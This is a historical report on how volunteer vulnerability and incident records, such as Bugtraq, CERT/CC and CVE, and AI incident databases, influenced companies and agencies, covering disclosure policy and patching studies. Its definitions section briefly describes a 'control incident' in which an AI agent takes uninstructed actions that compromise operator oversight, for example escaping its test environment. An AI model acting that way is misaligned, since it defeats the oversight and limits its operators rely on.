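# How volunteer records of technical threats shape official responses to AI harms

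## What grassroots threat documentation is and how institutions respond to it

Grassroots documentation is a record of threats or harms started by people with no official mandate to keep it. Bugtraq, an early example, was a public mailing list where hackers and system administrators posted security holes from 1993 onwards. The AI Incident Database is a later example, in which a nonprofit collects reports of harm from artificial intelligence. The people who keep these records can describe a danger but can rarely remove it, because only the company that makes a program can change its code for every customer, and only a court or an agency can cancel an unlawful decision. Institutions, in this report, are the companies, courts, regulators, standards bodies and governments with the power to act on these records.

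### Vulnerability, flaw, incident, harm

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can use to break a product's security, as when a hotel door lock opens with the key card of any other room. An AI flaw is a condition in an AI system that could lead to harm, even if nobody exploits it and no harm has yet occurred. For example, a navigation app that sends tall lorries towards a low bridge has a flaw from the day it goes on sale. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is alleged to have caused harm or nearly done so, such as a lorry following the app's route and hitting the bridge. Harm is what people suffer as a result, such as the driver's broken arm.

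People can learn about a danger from a list of flaws before anyone gets hurt, but they can't tell from it how many people will be. A list of incidents includes only things that have already gone wrong, and one flaw can account for hundreds of entries.

Definitions also differ between bodies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" as the broadest term and counts a policy violation as an incident even if nobody suffers a loss. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a much narrower category, the "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An agent that escapes its test environment without hurting anyone qualifies, but the lorry and the bridge do not. Two weeks later, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), whose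 title uses the US agencies' new term for AI, "super intelligence", applied "incident" to attacks on AI systems and to harms from misuse or malfunction.

These differences determine which organisations will accept a report. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, CERT/CC (a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University) accepts vulnerabilities, the US cybersecurity agency CISA accepts security incidents, and the AI Incident Database accepts both and more. Someone who spots the low-bridge problem before any crash would have neither a vulnerability nor a security incident to report.

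### The 1988 worm and the founding of CERT/CC

CERT/CC was created in response to a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it on 2 November 1988. It spread through two holes in common Unix software, guessed passwords and links between computers set up to trust each other. Fewer than 100,000 machines were probably online then, and only a few thousand people looked after them, according to *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), a retrospective from CERIAS, Purdue University's security centre.

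The fullest official account of the worm is *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Newspapers reported about 6,000 infected computers. Someone had calculated that figure by taking MIT's estimate that 10 percent of its own machines were infected and applying it to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated 1,000 to 3,000. There was no official count because no organisation was responsible for making one.

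University experts did most of the repair work. A group at Berkeley posted patches within about a day, and most sites were clean by the evening of 4 November. But users had not known whom to tell and fell back on telephone and fax. Many sites unplugged themselves from the network, which protected them but cut them off from news of the fixes.

That same month DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had funded the early internet, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team and placed its coordination centre, CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. DARPA's announcement (1988) described it as a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. It had five staff and more than 100 specialists on call, but no authority to give orders.

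*Computer Emergency Response* (Pethia and van Wyk, 1990) describes how CERT/CC handled a reported vulnerability. Staff first checked that the report was genuine. They then passed it to the vendor (the company or project that makes the product and can fix it) and explained how serious the threat was: whether intruders were already using the hole, how widely it was known, and whether it could be exploited remotely. Once a fix or workaround existed, CERT/CC drafted an advisory, let the vendor review it, and sent it out by mailing list. Richard Pethia, who managed the centre, told a US Senate subcommittee in 1996 that it published nothing before that point unless there was a major threat. The reasoning was that intruders traded information quickly while overworked administrators struggled to keep up.

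By Pethia's figures, the centre received about 35 new vulnerability reports a quarter in 1995, or some 140 over the year, and he lists 18 advisories for that year. Some of the reports were presumably duplicates, but under this policy a system administrator who relied on advisories still heard about only a small part of what CERT/CC knew. By then people had been arguing for years over how much to reveal, for instance on Zardoz, an exclusive security mailing list whose last known issue dates from 1991, according to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*.

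### From a record to a response

Six things have to happen before a record changes what an institution does. Someone has to notice a problem, write it down, and get others to verify it, and people have to settle on a name for it. The problem then has to reach a body with the power to act, and that body has to act. These steps don't always happen in this order, and any of them can fail.

Technical threats are hard to notice. Even though the worm slowed computers to a crawl, many system managers lacked the expertise to see that a program was attacking them. People affected by AI often cannot see the cause. For example, a job applicant turned down by a screening program sees only a rejection.

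Some incidents are never recorded because the victims don't report them. Pethia told the senators that organisations often kept quiet about attacks for fear of losing their customers' confidence. A private person may be ashamed, may have signed a settlement, or may not know that anyone keeps a list.

Incident records need verification because contributors can be mistaken. John Howard of Sandia National Laboratories reconstructed seven years of CERT/CC files and found that 268 of 4,567 incidents were false alarms (Howard, 1998, *Security Incidents on the Internet*). Press reports needed checking too. In March 1990, some news agencies reported a virus loose on the internet, but CERT/CC said it could confirm only a persistent intruder using old, known security holes.

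A shared name lets two people find out that they are looking at the same thing, but AI records are weak on this point. Longpre and colleagues found that the main incident collections classify harms under schemes that do not translate into one another. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related AI incidents from three such collections, warns that separate entries may describe related events, so its totals count reports rather than distinct events.

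The most visible failure in 1988 was in getting reports to a body with power, and that step still fails. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had channels for reporting flaws. Recipients do not pass reports on to other affected companies by default, so someone who finds a flaw common to many systems has to report it to each developer separately.

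The response to a threat can fail even after the flaw has been found and a patch sent out. Berkeley sent out a patch for a hole in a file-transfer program in October 1988. Over the next two months, intruders used the same hole at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where the vendor of some of the computers had not yet released a fix, and at the Mitre Corporation, where staff had patched many machines but missed the one the intruders found.

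### Absorbed, ignored, formalized

An institution absorbs a grassroots record when it takes over the record, or the people or methods behind it, without preserving the original project. If the work continues inside an institution and the volunteers' project has closed, changed hands or lost its original purpose, the institution has absorbed the record.

Showing that an institution ignored a record takes more evidence than people tend to offer. The institution must have had the power to act, must have known of the record or been able to find it easily, and must have done nothing about it. Testing this requires the date when the record reached the institution or was public and easy to find, then a search for any later change in a product, rule or decision. A denial without any such change counts as ignoring the record. If nobody outside a record's own circle could have found it, the record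 failed to reach the institution and was not ignored.

A practice is formalized when it becomes a written rule, a standard, a funded programme or a law. It should have a text or budget that people can point to, and it should be able to continue if the people who started it leave. CERT/CC meets both criteria because DARPA funding turned the improvised response of November 1988 into a standing service.

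One record can meet several of these tests in turn. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Microsoft's Windows NT. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* quotes the company's reply that the problem "is not a security flaw". Judged in 1997, the case would have counted as ignored. Hackers documented Microsoft's weaknesses for several years while, according to people interviewed for the paper, the company stonewalled. After 2002 Microsoft hired some of those hackers. In 2010 it published a policy of coordinated disclosure, under which researchers tell the vendor first and publish after a fix or an agreed deadline. An international standard on the subject followed in 2014.

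### Survival, bias and influence

Three yardsticks make it possible to compare records as different as a mailing list and a court database.

Whether a volunteer project survives depends on who pays for it, who does the daily work, and who takes over when the founder leaves. Official backing helps, though not always on the terms people expect. Unlike a volunteer project, CERT/CC had a government sponsor to fall back on. In 1989 it planned to rely on DARPA's money for three to five years, until the internet community saw its value and other funding appeared. Seven years later DARPA was still its sponsor.

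Reporting bias is the gap between the harms that occur and the harms that get recorded. Suppose two AI systems each cause 1,000 harms in a year, and people report 10 percent of the first system's harms and 1 percent of the second's. The record then holds 100 entries for the first system and 10 for the second, so a reader who trusts it will think the first is ten times as dangerous. Dividing each count by its reporting rate would correct this, but nobody knows the rates. Changes in reporting rates can also hide trends. If the first system's harms fall by half while its reporting rate doubles, the record still shows 100 entries.

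Howard's work on the CERT/CC files is a rare attempt to estimate how many attacks go unreported. One US defence study implied that victims reported 1 attack in 140 and another implied 1 in 8, so his estimates of the total number of attacks in 1995 ran from 40,000 to 2.5 million. Incidents were easier to estimate, because he defined an incident as a group of related attacks, and a report of any one of them could reveal it. If each attack has a chance *p* of being reported, independently of the others, an incident made up of *a* attacks has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*a* of being reported. At 1 in 140, an incident of ten attacks is reported about 7 percent of the time and an incident of a thousand attacks almost always. Howard concluded that CERT/CC had heard of nearly every severe incident.

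That conclusion does not carry over to harms that happen to one person, once, in private, because they have only one chance to be recorded. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) also describes entry into a database as a funnel of successive filters: somebody must recognise the harm as an AI failure, somebody must report it, a database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's scope. Biases multiply across these filters. If each filter passes half of the cases from one group of victims and a quarter from another, a twofold disadvantage at each filter becomes a sixteenfold one by the end.

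The reporting process favours sudden, dramatic harms to articulate English speakers. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* adds that dependency and other slow harms rarely produce a reportable event, and that none of its 1,331 cases contains a child's own account. A company's fame may also affect how many incidents are recorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors, links OpenAI to more incidents than any US-listed company except Alphabet. That may reflect more harm, more users or more press attention, and the count cannot separate them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, expects underreporting in the AI Incident Database to grow, partly because individual cases may stop being news as AI becomes routine.

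A record's influence is what changed because of it, and that cause is hard to establish. Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority in 2002, after hackers had publicly embarrassed the company for years. The official summary of *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman's longer report on the period, calls the hackers' own efforts "sufficient" to turn a fringe subculture into a recognised profession. That seems too strong. Their shorter article also mentions the dotcom boom, the scramble over the Y2K date bug and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which all brought money and official interest into computer security. The Code Red worm had also infected some 359,000 machines in under 14 hours in 2001 by attacking Microsoft's servers. The hackers probably made themselves the obvious people to hire once the demand arrived, which is a real but smaller influence.

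When journalists, lawyers and officials work on a problem while volunteers are recording it, it is hard to tell whether the volunteers' record influenced the official response. This is harder still for AI incidents because the databases draw largely on press reports, so an official who responds to a case may have read the newspaper and never opened the database. Specific evidence usually settles the question, such as a patch note that credits the person who reported the vulnerability or a judgment that cites the volunteers' record. Without such evidence, one can check whether the institution used information that only the record could have supplied, such as a count of cases that no newspaper had compiled.

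## Bugtraq and the CERT/CC 45-day disclosure rule

In 1993, system administrators mostly had to wait for CERT/CC to tell them about new security holes, and it generally published nothing until a fix or workaround existed. On 5 November of that year, Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list that anyone could join and that sent each subscriber's messages to all the others without an editor reviewing them. When Chasin restated the charter in *FROM THE MODERATOR* (1994), he said the list was for "detailed" discussion of holes in Unix, the family of operating systems then common on internet machines, including how to exploit and fix them. He did not want people using it to break into systems.

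### Why administrators wanted more than CERT/CC gave them

Judging by subject lines, at least 19 of the 34 messages in the first surviving week of the Bugtraq archive (1993) concerned a single CERT/CC advisory, and one came from an employee of Sun, a vendor. CERT/CC had issued the advisory, *xterm Logging Vulnerability* (1993), on 11 November, about a program that opens a command window on Unix. Dave Hayes of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wrote in *Xterm security hole* (1993) that he couldn't tell whether he had to switch off the program's logging feature altogether. Peter Shipley, a hacker, posted an explanation of how to exploit the hole. Brian Bartholomew, a mathematician at the University of Florida, thanked him the same day (1993) for sparing readers the "legal noise". Dave Goldberg of the Mitre Corporation tried the exploit and reported that it did not work on his machine.

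Subscribers complained above all that the advisories were vague. In *Pro Disclosure* (1994), Carl Corey agreed with another subscriber that CERT/CC tended to only name a faulty program and list the vendors with patches. Anyone running an unlisted version couldn't tell whether it had the same bug. In *Old vulnerability disclosure please?* (1994), Michael Neuman of Los Alamos National Laboratory asked for details of six holes from 1990 to 1993 so he could check whether newer operating systems had repeated the old mistakes.

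The other complaint was that CERT/CC was slow. Jim Littlefield wrote in December 1994 that administrators heard nothing from it until intruders had used the bug against them or a vendor produced a fix, months or years later. He preferred 8LGM, a hacker group that published its own alerts, because he could at least check whether his systems were exposed and disable the faulty part. Perry Metzger had phoned CERT/CC for help and found it had no procedure for him to prove that he could be trusted with information.

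CERT/CC also had defenders on the list. Paul Vixie, replying to Corey (1994), thought it a good service to tell vendors about a bug before everybody knew of it, though he conceded that some vendors ignored the warning. Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue, pointed out that many administrators had less than a year's experience of Unix and needed fixes that worked without further help. He expected wide disclosure to speed up few vendors. That November he said he would advocate publishing exploits immediately if somebody showed him evidence that it did more good than harm.

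### Moderation

By October 1994 Bugtraq had about 2,000 members. After someone posted what looked like credit card numbers, Chasin, back from an absence, threatened to start vetting messages. Subscribers disagreed about this. Andrew Hughes (1994) sided with a member who feared censorship and suggested that anyone who wanted a moderated list should set one up. Quentin Fennessy (1994) worried about delay, because subscribers' recent useful comments on a hole in the mail program Sendmail would have sat in a queue if the moderator had been on holiday.

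Chasin first tried removing subscribers who cluttered the list. In May 1995 he announced in *From the moderator* (1995) that he had removed 43 of its 2,500 subscribers in two days. On 5 June he made Bugtraq a moderated list, citing a "ridiculous amount of noise" in *MESSAGE FROM MODERATOR* (1995), and promised to lift the moderation if the traffic improved. The same day he moved the list to netspace.org, whose staff had offered to host it.

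Even so, Chasin's May guidelines for Bugtraq expressly allowed exploit programs, along with patches and accounts of dealing with vendors. According to Goerzen and Coleman, moderators in later years also filtered out card numbers and the occasional exploit program with hidden malicious code.

Who posted to Bugtraq mattered as much as its rules. Hackers posted alongside people with university, NASA and Mitre addresses, and readers judged a post by whether its technique worked. Many of the hackers later became known as security researchers, an identity Goerzen and Coleman trace partly to lists like this one. Bugtraq's record was incomplete because it held only what people chose to post, and someone with a working secret exploit had good reason to keep quiet.

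### Hackers against Microsoft

Chasin had meant Bugtraq for Unix, but people soon began posting complaints about Microsoft. One poster in 1995 called the company's Windows 95 encryption a "Bad Joke" and wanted the mass media to know about it. By 1997, discussion of flaws in Windows NT, Microsoft's system for businesses, took up so much of Bugtraq that the consultant Russ Cooper started a separate list, NTBugtraq.

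Pwdump, Jeremy Allison's password tool from that March, worked only for someone who already had administrator rights. Microsoft cited this when it denied there was a flaw, and told customers to protect their administrator accounts. The argument has some merit, since an administrator can already do almost anything on a machine. But people reuse passwords, so a stolen list can also give access to other machines, and Microsoft was selling NT as a safer alternative to Unix. According to Goerzen and Coleman, most of the security community thought there was a flaw.

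That summer in Las Vegas, Al Walker, a hacker known as Hobbit, listed weaknesses in Microsoft's products at the Black Hat conference while Paul Leach, who directed NT's architecture, interrupted from the audience. Between Black Hat and the hacker convention DEF CON, Microsoft employees took Walker and two other critics to dinner. Yobie Benjamin called the dinner a "good first effort", but Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, of the Boston hacker group L0pht, thought the Microsoft staff had been ordered to come: "They were so not getting it." Carl Karanan, who ran NT marketing, told a trade paper that the hackers did a service and that the company was listening.

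The L0pht wasn't persuaded. About two weeks later it sent Bugtraq a long message that mixed insults with technical detail, to go with a new version of its own password tool. The hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow then released a program that let an attacker control a Windows machine remotely, and publicized it as widely as it could.

Microsoft changed its priorities only in 2002, nearly five years after the dinner. It then hired hackers including Window Snyder, who came from the Boston scene and started BlueHat, a company conference to which she invited other hackers. A L0pht member summed up the new attitude as "If you can't beat them, hire them". Adam Shostack, a security specialist who was present for much of the period, later wrote that Goerzen and Coleman had captured it well. However, their history relies heavily on interviews with the hackers' side and shows less clearly how the argument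 went inside Microsoft.

### The 45-day rule

CERT/CC acted before Microsoft did. Under a policy that took effect on 9 October 2000, it would publish every vulnerability reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. The deadline mattered because, under the old practice, a vendor could delay publication by not producing a fix.

CERT/CC (2000) allowed itself to publish before the 45 days were up if attackers were already using a vulnerability or the threat was especially serious, and later if a fix meant changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It sent vendors the report as soon as practical, with the reporter's name unless that person objected, and vendors could negotiate another date. It credited the reporter publicly and promised to include a vendor's objections even where it disagreed with them. It still published the most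 serious vulnerabilities as advisories, and now published less serious ones, many of which it would previously have kept to itself, as "vulnerability notes".

CERT/CC refused to distribute exploits because it believed far more people suffered from their malicious use than benefited from having them. It also would no longer wait indefinitely for vendors. Without a responsible channel, it wrote, people who find vulnerabilities "often feel they have no choice" but to publish them to force the vendor to act.

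One reason CERT/CC gave for changing its rule matches what Bugtraq's subscribers had been saying and doing for seven years. Shawn Hernan, who led vulnerability handling at CERT/CC, told the reporter Robert Lemos that he saw a trend towards the middle, between immediate publication and complete silence. In the same article, *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000), Elias Levy of SecurityFocus, the company that by then ran Bugtraq, claimed that full disclosure had gone from an extreme view to the accepted one in ten years.

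However, CERT/CC never mentioned Bugtraq in the policy, and hackers had already been writing their own deadlines. In 1999 the Nomad Mobile Research Center, a hacker group, promised vendors a month's notice for the worst problems and a week to respond to the rest, according to Duo. In 2000 a researcher called Rain Forest Puppy posted a policy to Bugtraq that gave a vendor five working days to reply, though not to produce a fix. So researchers were already circulating deadlines that ran whether or not the vendor cooperated. CERT/CC set a longer deadline and said that even 45 days could be tough for a large organisation.

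Full disclosure probably made silence untenable for CERT/CC, because a hole it withheld might appear on Bugtraq the next morning, but CERT/CC probably chose the terms of its policy itself. It formalized the deadline and the public credit and left out the exploits, which Bugtraq's users had valued for testing their own systems. Hernan hoped that the policy would calm the fame-seeking among researchers. A few days before it took effect, Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian bug hunter, published a hole in Internet Explorer after giving Microsoft 24 hours' notice.

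### The case against publishing everything

The most common objection to full disclosure was that published exploits gave attack tools to people who could never have written them. In July 2000 Marcus Ranum, the founder of an intrusion-detection software company, told the Black Hat conference that full disclosure was creating "armies and armies of script kiddies", meaning unskilled attackers who run other people's programs. He compared people who wrote such tools to weapons dealers.

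In USENIX's *A Note on Security Disclosures* (2000), security engineer Brian Martin tested the charge that publishing exploits leads to more attacks. He took eight exploits published between January 1999 and August 2000 and compared average daily website defacements in the 14 days before each release with those in the 28 days after it. Defacements tended to rise. This evidence is fairly weak because Martin chose cases that stood out, defacements were growing over much of the period anyway, and some of the jumps came only months later, which he attributed to early versions that didn't work well. Stronger evidence comes from the summer of 2000, when two exploits that worked mainly against Linux came out within a month. Defacements of Linux machines climbed while those of Windows NT machines fell for a time, which a general rise in vandalism would not explain.

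The magazine's editor added that intruders had broken into his home systems within two hours of an exploit's publication. The vendor released a fix within four hours, too late to prevent the break-in.

Other critics called it extortion to threaten a vendor with publication. In 1994 the software company SCO complained that 8LGM had refused to wait while SCO's engineers were frantically preparing patches, a complaint that survives in Richard Huddleston's reply (1994). Huddleston thought the episode supported measured disclosure, with full details published eventually. The Anti-Security movement, which had a website by 2001, wanted nobody to publish exploits at all and accused security companies of scaring customers into buying products. In 2002, David Litchfield demonstrated attack code against a Microsoft database at Black Hat. He came to suspect that attackers had used it as a template for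 the Slammer worm, which infected 75,000 machines within minutes, and he began to doubt the value of publishing sample code.

Defenders of full disclosure answered that secrecy had already failed. Simson Garfinkel wrote in CSO Magazine (2005) that he had repeatedly heard of people who reported a hole to a company and got no reply. Levy told Lemos that some vendors would not fix a problem without proof that somebody could exploit it. A rebuttal to Ranum's camp, *anti hacking method of full disclosure under attack*, argued that suppression would keep the knowledge from administrators but leave it with the underground. It gave the example of an IT manager who does nothing when he hears that the network is insecure, but finds the money once someone shows him his own cracked password.

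Martin himself gave the best counterargument to his own data. Defacements are public and easy to count, but a hacker may quietly use an unpublished exploit for a year without leaving a trace that anyone recognises, and none of those break-ins would appear in Martin's graphs. He thought a few dozen vandalised web pages were the lesser evil if publication led to a patch that protected thousands of sites. That holds only if vendors patch faster once a hole is public and administrators install the patch.

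### Did disclosure speed up patches?

Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang sought the kind of evidence Spafford had asked for by combining records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to measure how long vendors took to release a patch. In the conference version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), they reported that disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to patch and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. In the journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), they wrote that disclosure raised the instantaneous probability of a patch "by nearly two and a half times".

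These are probably the same result, since 137 percent more is 2.37 times as much. Arora and colleagues used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a patch appears on a given day if it has not appeared already, so the result does not mean that 137 percent more holes ever got a patch. If the daily chance is constant, at *h* for an undisclosed hole and 2.37*h* for a disclosed one, the average waits are 1/*h* and 1/(2.37*h*) days. A 29-day gap between them implies waits of about 50 days without disclosure and 21 with it. Real patching is less regular, but this calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect.

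They also found that vendors patched severe holes sooner, that open-source projects patched faster than closed-source companies, and that vendors responded more slowly to holes that had not gone through CERT/CC. The last result complicates the case for Bugtraq, because it suggests that vendors responded not only to publication but also to an intermediary they knew and whose analysis they presumably trusted.

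They checked their results against a second public data set and found them consistent. Derek Jones was less sure when he reanalysed data they had released, in the Shape of Code post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016). He describes the data as coming from the US National Vulnerability Database for 2001 to 2003, so it may be that second set. In the raw data, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities stayed unpatched for longer than those reported only to the vendor, contrary to popular belief. Jones suspected that researchers tended to report dangerous vulnerabilities privately and that vendors fixed dangerous ones first. After allowing for severity, year and type of vendor, he concluded that patches took 35 percent longer under private disclosure, or 63 percent longer in a later model. By his reading, the benefit of publicity was around 90 percent for minor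 vulnerabilities but only about 13 percent for severe ones.

Jones called part of his own calculation "hand waving", and his first model explained only about 15 percent of the variation. His model, like Arora's, estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so a positive figure for private reports would ordinarily mean that vendors patched those holes sooner. That fits the raw curve but contradicts his conclusion. The effect was also unstable. At average severity, the coefficients in his first model put the patching rate for private reports at about 2.8 times the public rate in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003.

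The journal paper is still the better evidence that publication leads vendors to patch faster, because its estimates held up on a second source. The size of the effect is much less certain, and a result from the early 2000s may not apply to companies that now send out updates automatically. Faster patching also does not guarantee fewer break-ins.

Later work gives little support to ever shorter deadlines. In a University of Idaho thesis, Wright studied several security firms' decision to shorten the grace period they gave vendors and found no evidence that periods under six months were effective. Lidestri and Rowe, at the US Naval Postgraduate School, found that the gap between disclosure and patch was spread symmetrically around zero, which suggests that patches came after disclosure about as often as before it.

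### Who gained

The hackers' gains were the most visible. A Bugtraq post under a real name served as a professional reference, and some hackers dropped their handles for that reason. Stephen Shepherd noted in *Vulnerability Disclosure* (2003) that public credit for publishing vulnerabilities validated hackers' professional services, but that publication also helped attackers. The security company @stake took over the L0pht, Snyder went to Microsoft, and others took government work after the attacks of September 2001.

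In 1997 the L0pht had been free to insult Microsoft on a public mailing list, but employment could limit such criticism. In September 2003 @stake dismissed its chief technology officer, Dan Geer, the main author of a paper on the dangers of Microsoft's monopoly. Microsoft was one of @stake's largest clients (USENIX, 2003).

Vendors gained time and some control over the disclosure date. Microsoft's 2010 policy of coordinated disclosure calls only for an advisory with limited details, even when a vendor doesn't respond. Researchers came to expect credit in return for waiting and later, under bug bounties, money. Administrators got more information than CERT/CC had given them before 2000, but less than Bugtraq had. Coordination is incomplete, at least in open-source software, where Liu, Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people publicly discuss over 21 percent of the holes on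 the CVE list (the shared catalogue of vulnerability names) before a patch exists.

Symantec acquired Bugtraq in 2002 when it bought SecurityFocus, which assured subscribers that the list's character would not change. That same year Len Rose started Full Disclosure, a list independent of any vendor. Broadcom took over Symantec's business in 2019 and sold part of it to Accenture in 2020, and posts to Bugtraq stopped during the handover. Jericho (2021), in *Saving Bugtraq*, described months of trying to find out who was now responsible for the list. On 15 January 2021 SecurityFocus told subscribers in *BugTraq Shutdown* (2021) that the list was closing. Accenture Security's *On Second Thought* (2021) reversed the decision two days later, after complaints from outside and from the company's own staff, many of whom had "entered the industry by subscribing to it".

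## CVE, the shared list of vulnerability names

In the 1990s, anyone comparing a Bugtraq post with a CERT/CC advisory first had to work out whether both described the same vulnerability. A well-known one was in phf, a phone-book program that came with web servers. It let outsiders run programs on the server by typing characters that the operating system treats as commands. Bugtraq called it "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family", CERT/CC called it "CA-96.06.cgi_example_code" and Purdue's CERIAS called it "http_escshellcmd".

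CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the list that gives each publicly known vulnerability one identifier. The phf hole, for example, is now CVE-1999-0067. Jackson wrote in *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* in January 2000 that the hole reportedly had ten names in different vendors' databases, and took phf to be a "packet handling function". *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, by Martin, Christey and Baker, lists twelve names, two of which differ only in capital letters.

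### A list and nothing more

David Mann and Steven Christey had trouble combining information from different security products while protecting the network of their employer, the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does technical work for the US government. MITRE used scanners, which probe machines for known holes, and intrusion detection systems, which raise an alarm when they detect an attack. Each product had its own list of holes, so when a scanner found one, staff had to read through the other products' descriptions to find more information about it.

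*Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) used the Network File System, which lets computers share files, as an example. One scanner ran 13 checks for vulnerabilities in it, two databases held 20 and 4 entries, and CERT/CC had 6 advisories. Nobody could tell from those figures how many vulnerabilities there were.

Mann and Christey doubted that people would agree on the design of a single large database, because a scanner company treats a vulnerability as something to probe for, an intrusion detection company as a pattern of attack, and a researcher as a type of programming error. They instead proposed a bare list, with a name for each vulnerability and enough description to tell it from the others. It was meant only as a "logical bridge" between existing databases. They compared computer security to chemistry before the periodic table. Lavoisier and his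 colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev found the order in them, and in the meantime chemists could at least agree on what they were talking about.

A common list also saves work. Translating *n* databases directly into one another takes a table for every pair, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tables, while mapping each database to a common list takes only *n*. For the twelve sources that named the phf hole, that is 12 tables instead of 66.

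Mann and Christey insisted that the list be public. Some of the most complete databases belonged to companies that controlled their distribution. They also noted that hackers' collections of exploits were in effect vulnerability databases, some of them "very comprehensive".

CVE was a bare list, so an administrator who looked up an entry did not learn how to fix the vulnerability, as MITRE's staff admitted in *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999). Fixing it required a fuller database, such as OSVDB, a larger one that volunteers later ran.

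### The board and the first 321 entries

Mann and Christey presented the idea at a Purdue workshop later that January. Gene Spafford, who had doubted the value of wide disclosure on Bugtraq, opened the workshop by urging security specialists to agree on names for vulnerabilities, as antivirus specialists did for viruses.

MITRE's staff then compiled a draft, which held 663 vulnerabilities by 28 April 1999. They took the entries from the lists used by six scanning tools and an intrusion detection system, an existing database, and the exploits on a well-known hacker site. Martin and colleagues also list posts to Bugtraq and NTBugtraq and CERT/CC's advisories as sources.

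The draft let people compare those sources for the first time without weeks of reading. Two scanning tools covered 30 and 41 percent of it, CERT/CC's advisories 14 percent and the hacker site 7 percent. The scanners' scores are inflated because MITRE had built the draft largely from scanners' lists. CERT/CC's low score fits its policy of publishing only on severe or widespread holes.

The CVE Editorial Board first met on 9 May 1999 in Baltimore. By September it had 23 members, four of them from MITRE. The board included Elias Levy of Bugtraq, Russ Cooper of NTBugtraq, Spafford, Adam Shostack, and people from CERT/CC, Cisco, IBM and several security companies.

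MITRE's employees started CVE and did the daily work, so it was not a grassroots record. Senior officials from US agencies, many of which paid for it, later formed a council to advise on its direction. But the staff relied on hackers and administrators, who had described security holes on public lists, and on unpaid outside board members, who checked the entries. MITRE did not absorb Bugtraq, which carried on as before. It formalized one step the lists had never managed, which was giving each vulnerability a shared name.

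An entry began as a candidate. MITRE checked that the hole was not already on the list and gave it a provisional number, which for phf would have been CAN-1999-0067. Candidates went to the board in batches, and members could vote to accept, modify, reject, split or merge each one. Members could vote to accept if the vendor had acknowledged the hole, or if they or somebody they trusted had reproduced it. Christey, who moderated the board, then announced an interim decision and gave members at least four days to object. If no objection changed his mind, he replaced "CAN" with "CVE".

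The word "exposures" in the name came from the board's disagreements over what counted as a vulnerability. Some organisations ran finger, a service that tells outsiders who is logged in to a machine, without concern, while others considered it a serious breach of policy. The board called such cases exposures, meaning conditions that could help an intruder but were not security holes in themselves. Badly configured systems were even harder to deal with because there were potentially thousands of ways to set one up badly, too many for the list to include.

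MITRE launched CVE to the public in September 1999 with 321 entries, fewer than half as many as in the draft. Board members from competing companies ran a stand together at a security conference. MITRE had deliberately kept the project small. Baker and colleagues credit CVE's progress to the decision to leave out categories, which gave people far less to disagree about.

### Vendors without "real input"

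Network Flight Recorder (NFR), which sold an intrusion detection system, was one of the companies on the board. Its chief executive was Marcus Ranum, who would attack full disclosure at Black Hat the following year. On 20 October 1999, Ranum wrote to the Firewall Wizards mailing list that he did not think vendors had "had a lot of real input into the effort". He had been surprised to find NFR in a press release when nobody had asked him.

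Ranum seems to have meant that a seat on the board gave vendors little influence. He can't have meant that MITRE had shut them out, because he knew that one of his senior staff sat on the board. The process partly supports his view, since MITRE's moderator made the final decision on every entry, but several vendors had given MITRE data for the draft.

He also had practical objections. A warning that somebody had "tried the old CVE-1999-0002" would mean nothing to its reader. NFR would have to add more than 500 of its own alerts to the list. A company that knew of a hole its competitors had missed would not want to register it. He expected vendors to wait and see.

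Bill Royds, replying from a Canadian government address, pointed out that the board had no users on it. He wanted it to include system administrators and corporate security staff. A month earlier, Baker and colleagues had written that MITRE must also consider end users.

### How the list became a standard

According to the CVE Program's *History*, 29 organisations had already declared 43 products CVE-compatible by December 2000. A compatible product had to let customers search by CVE name but could keep its own label beside that name, so Ranum's customers did not have to read bare numbers.

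Governments then pushed organisations to use the list. In 2002 NIST, the US standards agency, recommended that federal agencies use it, and in 2004 a US defence agency required CVE identifiers in certain security products. NIST also built the National Vulnerability Database on top of the list, adding information that CVE's founders had deliberately left out. The International Telecommunication Union, an intergovernmental body that sets telecoms standards, adopted CVE in 2011. People who set up AI incident records later used CVE as a partial model.

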